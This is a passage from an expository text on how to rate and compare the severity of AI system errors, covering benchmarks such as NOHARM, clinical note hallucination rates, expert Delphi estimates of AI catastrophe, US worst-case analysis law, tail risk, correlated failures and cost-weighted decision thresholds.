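The fixed categories give an answer, but it depends on details that seem unimportant. Khlaaf's table would rate the refusals critical, because they are consequential errors affecting many people, and the death catastrophic. The military scale would rate 1,000 refusals of $3,000 each critical if the lost benefits count as a monetary loss. At $12,000 each, the refusals would total $12 million and fall in the same category as the death.

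Before comparing the two cases, the assessor should find out what the refusals led to. Some applicants may have lost their homes or stopped buying medicine. If one of the 1,000 died as a result, the comparison becomes easy, because both cases include one death and one of them also includes 999 other refusals. If the agency corrected every refusal within a week and nobody suffered lasting harm, most people would probably consider the death worse.

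Between these extremes, deciding how many smaller harms are as bad as one large harm is a moral judgment that more evidence cannot settle. Anyone who adds harms into a single score has to assume an answer, as Wu and colleagues did when they gave a severe medical error the weight of 24 mild ones. The assessor can at least report the death and the refusals separately, so that decision-makers can see what they are trading off.

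### An error corrected after a year

An agency can reverse a wrong decision without reversing the harm. Paying a year of missing benefits with interest restores the money, but it does not undo any eviction the applicant went through or expensive loan they took out in the meantime. In the clinic network, a nurse can change a label from "routine" to "urgent" in a second, but if the patient has had sepsis for three days, the correction may come too late.

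A rater therefore needs to consider how long the harm lasts and how much of it remains after the error is corrected. The military scale covers this only partly. It distinguishes permanent from temporary disability and reversible from irreversible environmental damage, but it puts a $100,000 loss in the same category whether the loss lasts a day or ten years. Khlaaf reserves her lowest category for errors without long-term harm, which would exclude the evicted applicant's case even though the agency eventually paid in full.

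Severity also depends on how likely a wrong decision is to be corrected. The possibility of an appeal makes a harm less severe only for people who know about it and can wait for the result, and often nobody tells them that software was involved. An assessor who rates every refusal as reversible because an appeals office exists is rating the procedure rather than what happens to applicants.

### What agreement between raters measures

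Since definitions leave so much to judgement, researchers often have several people rate the same harm. A high percentage of agreement can be misleading when severe harm is rare. Suppose the clinic network gives two doctors 100 old messages that its clinics answered late and asks each to mark those where the delay could have caused severe harm. Each doctor marks eight, but only four are the same. The doctors agree on 92 of the 100 messages, but on only four of the 12 that at least one of them marked.

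A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance, it is:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Two doctors who each marked 8% of the messages at random would agree on 0.08 × 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.92, or about 85%, of them. With an observed agreement of 92%, kappa is therefore about (0.92 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) = 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The ratings could be wrong even with a kappa of 1, because both doctors may share a mistaken belief about how quickly an illness gets worse.

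### How physicians rated harm in NOHARM

NOHARM, the benchmark of AI medical advice by Wu and colleagues, is a detailed attempt to measure severity. Its mid-2026 version has 1,100 tasks, consisting of 100 cases and 1,000 variants that change details but not the correct advice. The cases are based on requests to specialists made at Stanford Health Care in 2023 and 2024. The researchers altered details to protect patients' identities, and specialists in ten fields approved the cases.

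The researchers used eight language models to generate appropriate and inappropriate actions for every case, then reduced the 17,278 proposed actions to 4,249. A panel of 29 board-certified physicians, 23 of them specialists or subspecialists, rated the actions. Three physicians rated each action without seeing one another's scores, for a total of 12,747 ratings.

They used a scale from 1 to 9 that combines whether a doctor should take an action with how bad a mistake would be. A 9 means the doctor should take the action and leaving it out could cause severe harm, while a 1 means taking it could cause severe harm. Scores of 8 and 2 stand for moderate harm, and 7 and 3 for mild harm. Actions scored from 4 to 6 are uncertain and carry no harm rating. The scale treats omissions and wrong actions alike, as the military categories do.

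Wu and colleagues report that the physicians agreed on 95.5% of appropriate and inappropriate actions, but they counted three scores as agreement if they lay within a three-point range. Scores of 7, 8 and 9 qualify, although one physician then expects mild harm from an omission, another moderate harm and the third severe harm. The physicians clearly agreed about what a doctor should do, but the figure is weaker evidence that they agreed about severity. Under a stricter definition, in which at least two scores are identical and the third differs by at most one point, agreement was 84%, but even one point can separate moderate from severe harm.

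The researchers call severe ratings "inherently noisy", so they counted a harm as severe only if all three physicians did, and otherwise moved it down one tier. Suppose the physicians rate independently and each recognises a truly severe omission 80% of the time. All three will recognise it in 51% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so the rule will move about half of these omissions to the moderate tier. If each physician overrates a moderate omission 20% of the time, all three will do so in fewer than 1% of cases, so the rule also prevents most exaggeration.

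This makes sense for comparing models, where a few false alarms about severity could distort the ranking. When choosing which hazards to examine more closely, the clinic network might instead include any harm that even one rater considers severe.

Under the unanimity rule, harm counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. By this measure, the systems' severe-harm rates ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and the rate for a hypothetical doctor who does nothing was 37%. Because this doctor makes every possible omission and takes no wrong action, the 37% is the share of cases with at least one action whose omission all three physicians rated as severe. The worst system's rate is about two-thirds of that, which is poor for a system that gives detailed advice.

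The percentages describe what could happen if a doctor treated the advice as a complete plan, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates of injury. The cases were mostly puzzling outpatient problems of low urgency, so the results may not apply to hospital patients or to ordinary messages like the clinic network's. The raters also considered only medical harm, so an unnecessary scan that cost a patient a month's wages would count only for its medical effects.

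Another limitation is that the grader matched advice to a list of actions, so it would probably not have scored a dangerous recommendation that was not on the list. All the models also did worse on reworded descriptions, even though physicians had checked that the changes should not affect the advice. A severity profile from one set of descriptions may therefore be too favourable.

### The trial with 101 physicians

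The mid-2026 version also includes a randomized trial in which 101 US generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases. For two cases they could use conventional resources but no AI, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. The order varied between physicians. Wu and colleagues scored the 606 plans against the same ratings they used for the models' advice, giving more weight to severe errors.

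The physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources alone, but still lower than leading models on their own. When they used AI, they averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case and left out many appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made. If they had adopted all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the answers they actually gave and GPT-5.4's.

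Some of this gap may come from disagreement about what a plan should contain. Many of the omissions in the benchmark concerned counselling and follow-up, and the researchers suggest that generalists and models may treat these as outside their role, although the instructions asked for complete plans. If a physician leaves out a follow-up appointment because the practice always arranges one, the grader records an omission even though the patient may be in no danger.

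The trial measured written plans, not patient outcomes. Its comparison between physicians who used AI and those who did not is weaker than the comparison between the assigned conditions, because physicians chose whether to use AI and may have used it in particular kinds of cases. The researchers recruited participants through social media and academic mailing lists, and about half of them worked at academic medical centres. For the clinic network, the trial offers some evidence that people fail to use good advice from AI, but it doesn't provide a catch rate, because the physicians were writing plans rather than checking labels.

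### Major and minor errors in medical notes

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) classed an error in an AI-written clinical note as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, and as minor otherwise. A language model wrote notes from transcripts of primary care consultations, and 50 doctors checked them for hallucinations and omissions on a platform called CREOLA. A hallucination was a sentence in the note that the transcript didn't support, and an omission was relevant information that the note left out.

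| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. Major hallucinations made up 0.65% of the note sentences and major omissions 0.58% of the transcript sentences, but the transcripts were almost four times as long as the notes. The figures per note are therefore more useful than these percentages to a doctor who has to sign a note.

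Major errors are easy to tell from minor ones because a doctor can usually judge whether a sentence would change the treatment. But the major category includes harms as different as being prescribed the wrong skin cream and having a fatal allergic reaction. Asgari and colleagues therefore then assessed the clinical risk of the major errors, using a method inspired by medical device certification.

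Two doctors checked each note, and a senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience settled their disagreements, so each sentence got one label. The final rates don't show how often the two doctors disagreed, because an error they agreed on counts the same as one the senior clinician had to decide.

The 450 notes also provide less evidence than notes from 450 separate consultations would, because the researchers used the same 25 consultations in 18 experiments. These experiments tested different prompts and procedures, some of which the researchers abandoned. In one experiment, the model had to extract facts from the transcript and then write the note from them. It made 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions, compared with 4 and 24 in an earlier experiment. A later prompt reduced the counts to 1 and 10. The overall rate of 1.47% is therefore an average over good and bad versions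 of a system, a mixture no doctor would encounter in practice. The study also cannot show how many major errors a doctor would notice before signing a note, or how many would eventually injure someone.

### AI graders and affected people as raters

Wu and colleagues used language models to grade the advice, because physicians could not have checked every answer to 1,100 tasks. On 1,410 labels, the grader agreed with three physicians at an average kappa of 0.804, with partial credit for near agreement. The physicians agreed with each other at 0.784. But these labels recorded whether a piece of advice contained an action on the list. The severity of leaving that action out came from the physicians' earlier ratings.

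The result supports using a model to apply severity ratings that people have already made. It does not show that a model could produce the ratings itself. To test that, researchers would need to compare the model's judgements of harm with those of physicians who had not seen the model's answers. Using the existing ratings for this test would take fairly little work, provided they were not in the model's training data.

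Patients did not rate the harms in either medical study. They may know less than clinicians about how sepsis develops, but they know more about some other consequences. For example, a nurse may record a false alarm as five lost minutes when the patient spent the night worrying about a phone call marked urgent. Doctors can also agree with one another because they share the same training. Wu and colleagues note that practice in academic medical centres strongly influenced their ratings, so a rural doctor whose patients live three hours from a hospital might rate the omission of an urgent referral differently.

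The clinic network could ask doctors to estimate the medical outcome of a delay and ask patients how bad each outcome would be for them. If the groups disagreed, it should keep both ratings, because averaging "mild" and "severe" would suggest a moderate harm that neither group had described.

### Expert estimates of catastrophe

Researchers cannot show raters cases of harms that have not happened, so Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts anonymously give ratings and reasons, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The 272 experts went through three rounds in late 2025. For each of 24 risks within their expertise, they estimated the probability that its harm over the next five years would fall into each of five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

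If organisations and governments take no further measures specific to AI, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. These were the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
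| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

The experts also considered a future with practical, cost-effective safeguards. Their average severity ratings were 0.36 to 0.53 points lower in that scenario, depending on the risk. The estimated chance of catastrophe remained above 10% for five risks, including dangerous capabilities and weapons, and was at least 5% for all 24. Saeri and colleagues described the safeguards briefly, so one expert may have imagined strict regulation while another imagined a few voluntary measures.

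The confidence intervals show how precisely the study measured the panel's average, not the range of individual opinions, which can be much wider. An average of 20% could come from experts who all answered 20%, or from a panel in which one in five was certain of a catastrophe and the rest ruled it out. The experts also spread their own probabilities widely, putting substantial shares on the middle levels as well as the top one. Saeri and colleagues interpret this as uncertainty about how much harm there will be, rather than whether there will be any.

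They do report agreement for a different set of ratings, on how vulnerable various groups are to each risk. They counted a consensus when 90% of the experts were within one point of the median on a five-point scale. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The experts disagreed more about the moderate ratings even though the rule was easier to meet there, since it allowed three different scores instead of two. Experts may also disagree more about moderate severity, but these figures do not establish it.

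Agreement after several Delphi rounds also differs from agreement among the NOHARM physicians, because the Delphi experts could read each other's reasons, while the physicians could not see each other's scores. Reading another expert's reasons can correct a misunderstanding, but it can also spread a persuasive mistake. The Delphi panel consisted of experts, who judged AI users and the wider public to be the most vulnerable groups, but those groups had no separate panel.

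The severity scale adds more uncertainty. Its "severe" level includes up to a million deaths, so an accident that kills 150 people and a war that kills 900,000 get the same rating. In dollars, "severe" ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" begins at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. The experts also had to combine several kinds of harm in one rating, and Saeri and colleagues suspect some may have focused on whichever was easiest to quantify. Risks to the welfare of AI systems were especially hard to rate because none of the scale's ten areas of harm directly covered them. Small changes in the thresholds could move a risk above or below 10%.

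The choice of threshold can change a result far more than that. Saeri and colleagues compare their estimates with those from forecasting tournaments, one of which defined a catastrophe as more than 800 million deaths. The tournament estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. Quoting these beside the Delphi study's 21.5% without the definitions would make the two groups of forecasters seem to disagree much more than they perhaps do.

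The percentages therefore record what a panel of experts believed in late 2025, and are weak evidence of how often catastrophes will occur. They still show a problem with ranking risks by average severity. Dangerous capabilities and false information differ by only 0.05 points on the five-point scale, so an organisation that ranked them this way would treat them as almost equal, even though the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information.

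## What counts as the worst case

When a classifier misses a skin cancer, raters can judge the error critical if they consider a typical outcome, or catastrophic if they consider the worst one. Asking every rater to consider the worst outcome would not ensure consistent ratings, because people use "worst case" in at least four senses.

| Sense | What it covers | Example for Tool A |
|---|---|---|
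| Worst conceivable outcome | Anything bad that someone can imagine and nobody can rule out | The tool hides every urgent message during an epidemic, and hundreds of patients die |
| Worst credible case | The most severe outcome that evidence and a plausible chain of events support | An update makes the tool label every message about chest pain "routine", and nobody notices for three months |
| Worst reasonably foreseeable outcome | The most severe outcome that a careful organisation ought to anticipate | Overworked nurses stop reading the routine queue |
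| Tail average | The average harm in the worst stated share of cases | About 3.5 serious harms a year in the worst 5% of years |

The chest-pain fault is credible because a model's behaviour can change with each release. If a fifth of the clinic network's urgent messages concern chest pain, the fault would cause Tool A to miss 50 of them in three months, as many urgent messages as it normally misses in a year. At a catch rate of 40%, the event tree would give three serious harms.

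An outcome's credibility depends on the evidence, while its foreseeability is a legal question of whether somebody should have anticipated it. A specialist who knows of faulty updates elsewhere might find the chest-pain fault credible even if nobody would blame a clinic manager for not anticipating it. US environmental lawyers argued for years over which of these outcomes a government agency has to analyse.

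### The worst-case rule in US environmental law

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before a major action that would significantly affect the environment. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued a rule for agencies that lacked important information about those effects. *Worst Case Analysis* (Masterman, 1989) describes what the rule required. The agency had to disclose the gap and fill it if the cost was not exorbitant. Otherwise it had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If it still wanted to go ahead, it had to include a "worst case analysis" and say how likely the worst case was. For example, an agency that did not know how many young fish a cooling-water plant would kill had to consider the loss of the whole fishery.

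Two federal appeals courts interpreted the rule broadly. When the Army Corps of Engineers planned to permit a supertanker port in Galveston, Texas, the government argued that the loss of a ship's entire cargo was too unlikely to analyse. The first court disagreed in 1983, because the rule addressed unlikely events by requiring the agency to state their probability. A year later, the second court ruled on herbicides that agencies sprayed on forests. Since nobody had established a safe dose, it told the agencies to assume in their worst case that the chemicals caused cancer, whether or not credible data supported this.

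In 1983 the Council proposed to exempt extremely improbable effects. Yost, who had led the drafting of the original rule, objected in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis* (1983) that this would defeat the rule's purpose. He argued that nobody would build a nuclear plant with a 60% chance of a meltdown within ten years, so a worst-case analysis is only useful for improbable disasters. He also thought the burden was small, since agencies wrote impact statements for fewer than 500 actions a year and courts had published fewer than five decisions on the rule in four years. The Council withdrew the proposal.

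The critics mainly complained that the task had no end. In the Council's summary of their comments, "one can always conjure up a worse 'worst case'" by adding another variable to the scenario. The risk researcher Paul Slovic wrote that the method had no link to the disciplines that study uncertainty and that nobody knew how to carry it out. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Petitioners* (1988) added that the rule did not specify how to do such an analysis, and that courts repeatedly sent agencies back to study remote possibilities.

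In 1986 the Council replaced the requirement with a rule that agencies summarise the credible scientific evidence on "reasonably foreseeable" effects and evaluate those effects with generally accepted methods. Such effects still included improbable catastrophes, provided that credible evidence supported the analysis and it did not rest on pure conjecture. One appeals court continued to require worst-case analyses, reasoning that the 1978 rule had only written down what earlier court decisions already required.

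The Supreme Court rejected that theory in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a planned ski resort in Washington State and its effect on a herd of mule deer. The justices held that earlier decisions had required agencies to discuss uncertain harms but had not prescribed worst-case analysis, and that the Council on Environmental Quality had good reasons for dropping the requirement. They also stressed that the Act requires agencies to study environmental harm but does not bar them from approving projects that cause it. After a proper analysis, the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if the whole herd would be lost.

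Five weeks before the ruling, the *Exxon Valdez* spilled more than ten million gallons of oil in Alaska, an accident much like the one the Galveston court had wanted analysed. Tutchton (1989), in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation*, argues that the old rule was dropped because it worked too well against projects that agencies favoured. His main evidence is who lobbied for the change, which does not show that their criticisms were wrong. He is more convincing when he compares the old and new rules and finds that both cover improbable catastrophes.

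The argument returned after the Macondo oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, when Flatt (2012) maintained in *The "Worst Case" May be the Best* that the Act itself still calls for worst-case analysis. Since then, the law has moved away from that view. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) finalized a February 2025 interim rule that removed all of the Council's regulations under the Act, including the 1986 text. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) describes a 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on nearly everything under the Act, including the scope of an analysis.

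The herbicide case shows the mistake of assessing an AI system by its worst conceivable outcome, and the Galveston case shows the mistake of ignoring a disaster because it is unlikely. The 1986 rule avoids both, but the credible evidence it requires is easier to find for oil tankers, which had spilled before, than for a technology whose worst accidents may not have happened yet. The rule also gives the assessor a description of a bad outcome but no measure for comparing two systems.

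### Two systems with the same expected harm

Suppose system X causes one serious injury every year. System Y causes none in 99 years out of 100 and 100 injuries in the remaining year. Both cause one injury a year on average, so their expected harm is equal.

The tail average separates them. To find it for the worst 5% of years, the assessor multiplies the harm in those years by its probability and divides by 0.05. Y's worst 5% consists of the 1% of years with 100 injuries and another 4% with none:

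(0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 0) / 0.05 = 20

For X, every year is the same and the result is 1.

| Serious injuries a year | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all years | 1 | 1 |
| Number not exceeded in 95% of years | 1 | 0 |
| Average over the worst 10% of years | 1 | 10 |
| Average over the worst 5% of years | 1 | 20 |
| Average over the worst 1% of years | 1 | 100 |

The measure in the second row is a common way to report a bad year, and it makes Y look safer than X because the disaster lies just beyond the cut-off. The tail average includes the disaster, but it depends heavily on the share of years the assessor chooses to average, so a report should state that share and preferably give results for several shares.

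Whether Y is worse than X depends on whether injuries do more harm when they happen close together. A hundred patients in one week could fill a region's intensive care beds, and some might die who would have survived in an ordinary week. If each injury is equally bad whenever it occurs, the case for preferring X is weaker, since X is certain to injure someone every year.

Y is also much harder to recognise, because it has a 90% chance of completing its first ten years without an injury, and a tail average estimated from that record would be zero. Extrapolating from ordinary years is risky whenever the harm is "fat-tailed", meaning that extremes are far more common than under a bell curve. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, illustrates this with US share prices between 1871 and 2021. A bell curve with the same average and spread would put the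 largest monthly fall at about 15%, but the largest actual fall was 26.4%. Pandemics also have fat tails, with a few of them causing most of the deaths.

### Why AI errors can arrive together

Tool A's figure of 3.5 serious harms in the worst 5% of years is based on the assumption that harms average one a year and occur independently. Harms from the chest-pain fault are not independent, because a single cause hides dozens of messages. The problem is greater when many organisations rely on one model.

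Suppose 60 clinic networks each face a 1% chance a year of a fault that seriously harms three patients. If they all use different tools whose faults are unrelated, an average of 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 networks will be affected each year, and all 60 will practically never have faults at once. If they all use the same tool and receive the same update, there is a 1% chance a year that the fault hits every network at once and seriously harms 180 patients.

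| | 60 unrelated tools | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| Expected serious harms a year | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Average over the worst 5% of years | About 8 | 36 |
| Harms if every network has the fault | 180, but practically impossible | 180, one year in 100 |

None of the 60 networks could find this difference in its own assessment, because each has the same 1% chance of three harms either way. Only someone who looks across all the customers, such as the vendor or a regulator, could find it. Buying from different vendors may help less than it seems to, because several products can run on the same underlying model or be trained on the same data. But a shared tool does make a fault easier to spot, and the vendor can fix it everywhere with one update.

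Attackers can also make errors cluster. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an AI model that detects phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords. If the first 100 attempts fail, the attackers use what they learned to design the next one. An assessor who treats the attempts as independent and equally difficult will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds. Once one does, the attackers can reuse it wherever the same model is in use.

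### What a test without severe errors shows

A tool that completes 3,000 independent test cases without a severe error could still have a true severe-error rate above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 1 in 1,000.

Dividing three by the number of clean cases gives an approximate upper bound on the rate of severe errors. A clean test on 3,000 urgent messages gives a bound of about 1 in 1,000. The clinic network receives 1,000 urgent messages a year, so that bound would allow one severe error a year. To bring it down to 1 in 100,000, the network would need a clean test on about 300,000 urgent messages, which would take 300 years to collect. A chatbot that answers a million health questions a day could make 1,000 severe errors a day and still be within the 1 in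 1,000 bound.

The same arithmetic applies to oil tankers. Tutchton reports that, according to Exxon, tankers had made 9,000 successful passages through Prince William Sound before the *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef. If the passages were independent and equally risky, that record could not rule out a disaster rate of 1 in 3,000.

Real tests are often weaker than the formula suggests because the cases are related. If the 3,000 cases are 30 rewordings each of 100 patient histories, and the tool handles all versions of a history equally well or badly, the test effectively has only 100 cases and the bound rises to about 3%. Even unrelated cases can miss a danger. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that some capabilities of general-purpose AI may appear only after deployment, and no number of laboratory cases would reveal those. More testing can improve the estimate for common and moderately rare errors,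 but an assessor needs other evidence for the rarest harms.

### Building scenarios for harms that have not happened

The alternative is to break a rare disaster into less rare steps and estimate each one. Touzet and colleagues call this risk modelling and insist that it needs both a scenario and an estimate. The scenario should name the event that starts it, the conditions that must be in place, the later events in causal order, the safeguards that might stop them and the final harm.

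For the chest-pain fault, the starting event is a faulty update from the vendor. Suppose the chance of one in a given year is 5%, the chance that the network's check misses it is 50%, and the chance that an undetected fault then lasts three months is 20%. The annual probability of the whole scenario is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. Measuring this directly would take centuries, but the network can test its check now by planting faults in a copy of the software.

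For steps without data, Touzet and colleagues recommend asking several experts for their judgement through a formal procedure and training them to give well-calibrated probabilities. Each estimate should be a range, because small uncertainties multiply across steps. If all three figures above could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the answer could be anywhere from one year in 1,600 to one in 25. A Monte Carlo simulation draws values from the ranges thousands of times and shows how often the result falls near either end. The assessor can later use Bayesian updating to combine the experts' estimates with new test results or incidents, with stronger evidence shifting the initial estimate more.

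The hardest part is working out which steps go wrong together. Suppose that in one year out of ten the nurses' catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, and that in one year out of ten the share of uncaught patients who come to serious harm rises from 10% to 30%. If both happen in the same year, Tool A's 50 missed messages lead to an expected nine serious harms. If the causes are unrelated, that happens in one year in 100. But a severe flu season could both exhaust the nurses and make the patients sicker, so the two could coincide as often as one year in ten. Touzet and colleagues find that published work on AI risk tends to neglect such links.

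Like an FMEA table, a scenario model contains only what somebody has thought of, and most published examples for AI cover a single field, such as cyberattacks. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that an AI system may also fail in ways that nobody has diagrammed, and they advise leaving a generous margin for risks the assessor has not foreseen. A scenario model gives a better-founded estimate than a clean test, but only for the disasters it includes.

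Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines and found that all five combine probabilities with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. Developers of current AI models find it difficult to give such guarantees because they cannot fully explain how the models work. An organisation can sometimes build a guarantee into the software around the model instead. The clinic network could add an ordinary software rule that sends every message containing the words "chest pain" to a nurse, however the tool labels it. The rule would prevent much of the damage from a faulty update, though it would miss a patient who writes about a tight feeling under the ribs.

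### The argument for deciding by the worst case

An assessor who has no usable probabilities might recommend the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, explains it with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. With option A you either get $100 or get shot, and with option B you either get $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely you are to be shot, B seems the sensible choice.

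Gardiner built his argument on three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and added a fourth. Applied to an AI system, it runs as follows:

1. Nobody can give reliable probabilities for the possible outcomes of deployment.
2. The worst of these outcomes is one that people could hardly accept.
3. People care little about what they would gain from deployment beyond what the cautious option already gives them.
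4. The threat is realistic.
5. Therefore the system's owner should choose the cautious option.

Phillips-Robins denies the first premise. He argues that everyone who makes a decision acts as if they had probabilities, that a regulator who does nothing is also making a bet, and that it would be better to make the estimate openly and improve it. Sunstein answers that an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, but this does not mean that the dogs know the odds. Similarly, experts will estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe if surveyed, but their willingness to do so is not in itself a reason to act on the estimate.

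The two are closer in practice than in theory. Sunstein accepts that complete ignorance is rare and that regulators can often place a risk between two limits, such as 1% and 5%. A test on 3,000 cases that finds no errors gives such limits, from zero to 1 in 1,000. The first premise is false for Tool A, because the network can count missed messages, but it is much more plausible for a disaster that a new general-purpose model might cause.

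The premise also matters for the common objection that maximin requires infinite caution. Phillips-Robins imagines a heart drug that would save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious defect that the trials missed. Maximin would reject the drug, which seems absurd, but Gardiner's argument as stated doesn't cover this case because the example includes a probability.

For AI, the third premise is the weakest. Sunstein says the argument is sound but trivial if caution costs almost nothing, since anyone would pay a dollar to avoid a possible catastrophe. But eliminating the worst cases of AI would also mean giving up very large gains in health, safety and wealth. He suggests asking how much worse the worst outcome is than the other bad ones, and how much people lose by avoiding it. Both questions can be answered roughly even without probabilities. For example, if allowing a technology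 could bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst, a ban would make little sense. Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) similarly concludes that maximin is generally a bad rule for regulation, but attractive under some conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

This reply does not refute the argument when the harms are most extreme. Someone who thinks a model could end human civilisation may value its benefits highly and still consider them small beside that loss. The disagreement is then about the fourth premise, that the threat is realistic.

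#### Imagination has no limit

Critics of the 1978 environmental rule would say that the fourth premise fails because a determined assessor can always add another misfortune. In an extreme case that Phillips-Robins describes, some scientists suggested that a particle accelerator might create a "strangelet", a clump of matter that would collapse the Earth. If such a suggestion were enough, anyone could stop any project by inventing a terrible outcome for it.

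Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic is meant to exclude such stories. Phillips-Robins objects that deciding what is realistic already requires a probability estimate, and that an assessor who has one might as well use it in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. This objection goes too far, because an assessor can have good grounds for dismissing the strangelet as physically far-fetched without being able to say whether a more plausible disaster has a 1% or 10% chance of happening. But it does show that assessors need to give reasons for where they draw the line. The 1986 rule offers a workable test, in which the assessor sets out the evidence for each step from the system to the harm and drops the scenario if any step rests on conjecture alone.

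#### Not deploying also has a worst case

Sunstein argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that every option carries risks, so requiring precaution against all of them rules out every option, including doing nothing. Phillips-Robins applies this to AI, which might design cures for the worst diseases or destroy humanity. A ban would remove both possibilities.

This objection applies to looking at only one option's worst case. Maximin compares the worst cases of all the options, which need not be equally bad. If a powerful model could cause an irreversible catastrophe, a government that delays it for a year still has the milder worst case, even though it may lose some medical advances for that year. This changes if the delay leaves people exposed to another catastrophe, such as a pandemic that the model would have helped to stop.

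Maximin cannot choose between options when their worst cases are the same. Phillips-Robins makes this point about pandemic policy, where no available measure rules out disaster. The clinic network has the same problem. A patient could die after an unread message with Tool A, Tool B or no tool, so the network has to ask how many patients each option would harm, and how often.

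## How severity is weighed against likelihood

Tool A misses 40 more urgent messages a year than Tool B, and Tool B raises 2,970 more false alarms. The clinic network cannot tell which tool is worse until it decides how many false alarms are as bad as one missed urgent message. If that number is above about 74 (2,970 ÷ 40), Tool A is worse, and if it is lower, Tool B is.

### The expected cost of each tool

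Let a false alarm cost 1 point and a missed urgent message *r* points. The expected cost of a tool over a year is then:

cost = *r* × missed urgent messages + false alarms

| A miss counts as | Tool A | Tool B | Flag nothing | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | 2,480 | 5,050 | 10,000 | 99,000 |
| 100 false alarms | 6,980 | 5,950 | 100,000 | 99,000 |

The two tools' errors are equally harmful when 40*r* = 2,970, which makes *r* about 74. A doctor who would accept 200 false alarms to avoid one miss should choose B, and so should one who would accept 500, so the network doesn't need an exact exchange rate.

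It helps to convert the points back into working hours and injuries. Suppose a false alarm takes five minutes of a nurse's time. B's extra false alarms then take about 250 hours a year. If nurses catch 80% of the missed messages, B causes 0.8 fewer serious harms a year than A, so the network would use about 310 hours of nursing time to prevent each serious harm. Many people would consider that worthwhile. It would still be worthwhile if the extra work halved B's catch rate to 40%, because B would then cause 0.6 serious harms a year, compared with one for A at a catch rate of 80%. It could stop being worthwhile if the false alarms also led nurses to dismiss correct flags.

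The break-even point depends on the share of messages that are urgent. If 5% were urgent instead of 1%, the same two tools would break even at about 14 points, because there would be five times as many emergencies to miss. It also depends on how well the network knows the miss rates. If a miss counts for 100 points, B loses its advantage when it misses 21 urgent messages a year instead of 10. A test on 100 urgent messages could easily fail to detect that difference.

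### When to flag a message

Many tools produce a probability, and someone has to choose the level at which the software raises a flag. Call the probability that a message is urgent *p*, the cost of a miss *M* and the cost of a false alarm *F*, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Leaving the message unflagged has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Flagging is cheaper when:

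*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss counts as much as 100 false alarms, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. If it counts as much as 10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The 1% threshold follows directly from the 100-to-1 weighting, though it may look far too cautious because a message that only just reaches it is almost certainly routine.

The formula works only if the probabilities are right. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, applied it to ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted. If missing a cancer is counted as nine times as bad as an unnecessary major operation, the formula gives a threshold of 10%, but the threshold with the least total harm, weighted this way, was 6% on the actual data. The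 clinic network could likewise test several thresholds on its own old messages instead of trusting a vendor's probabilities.

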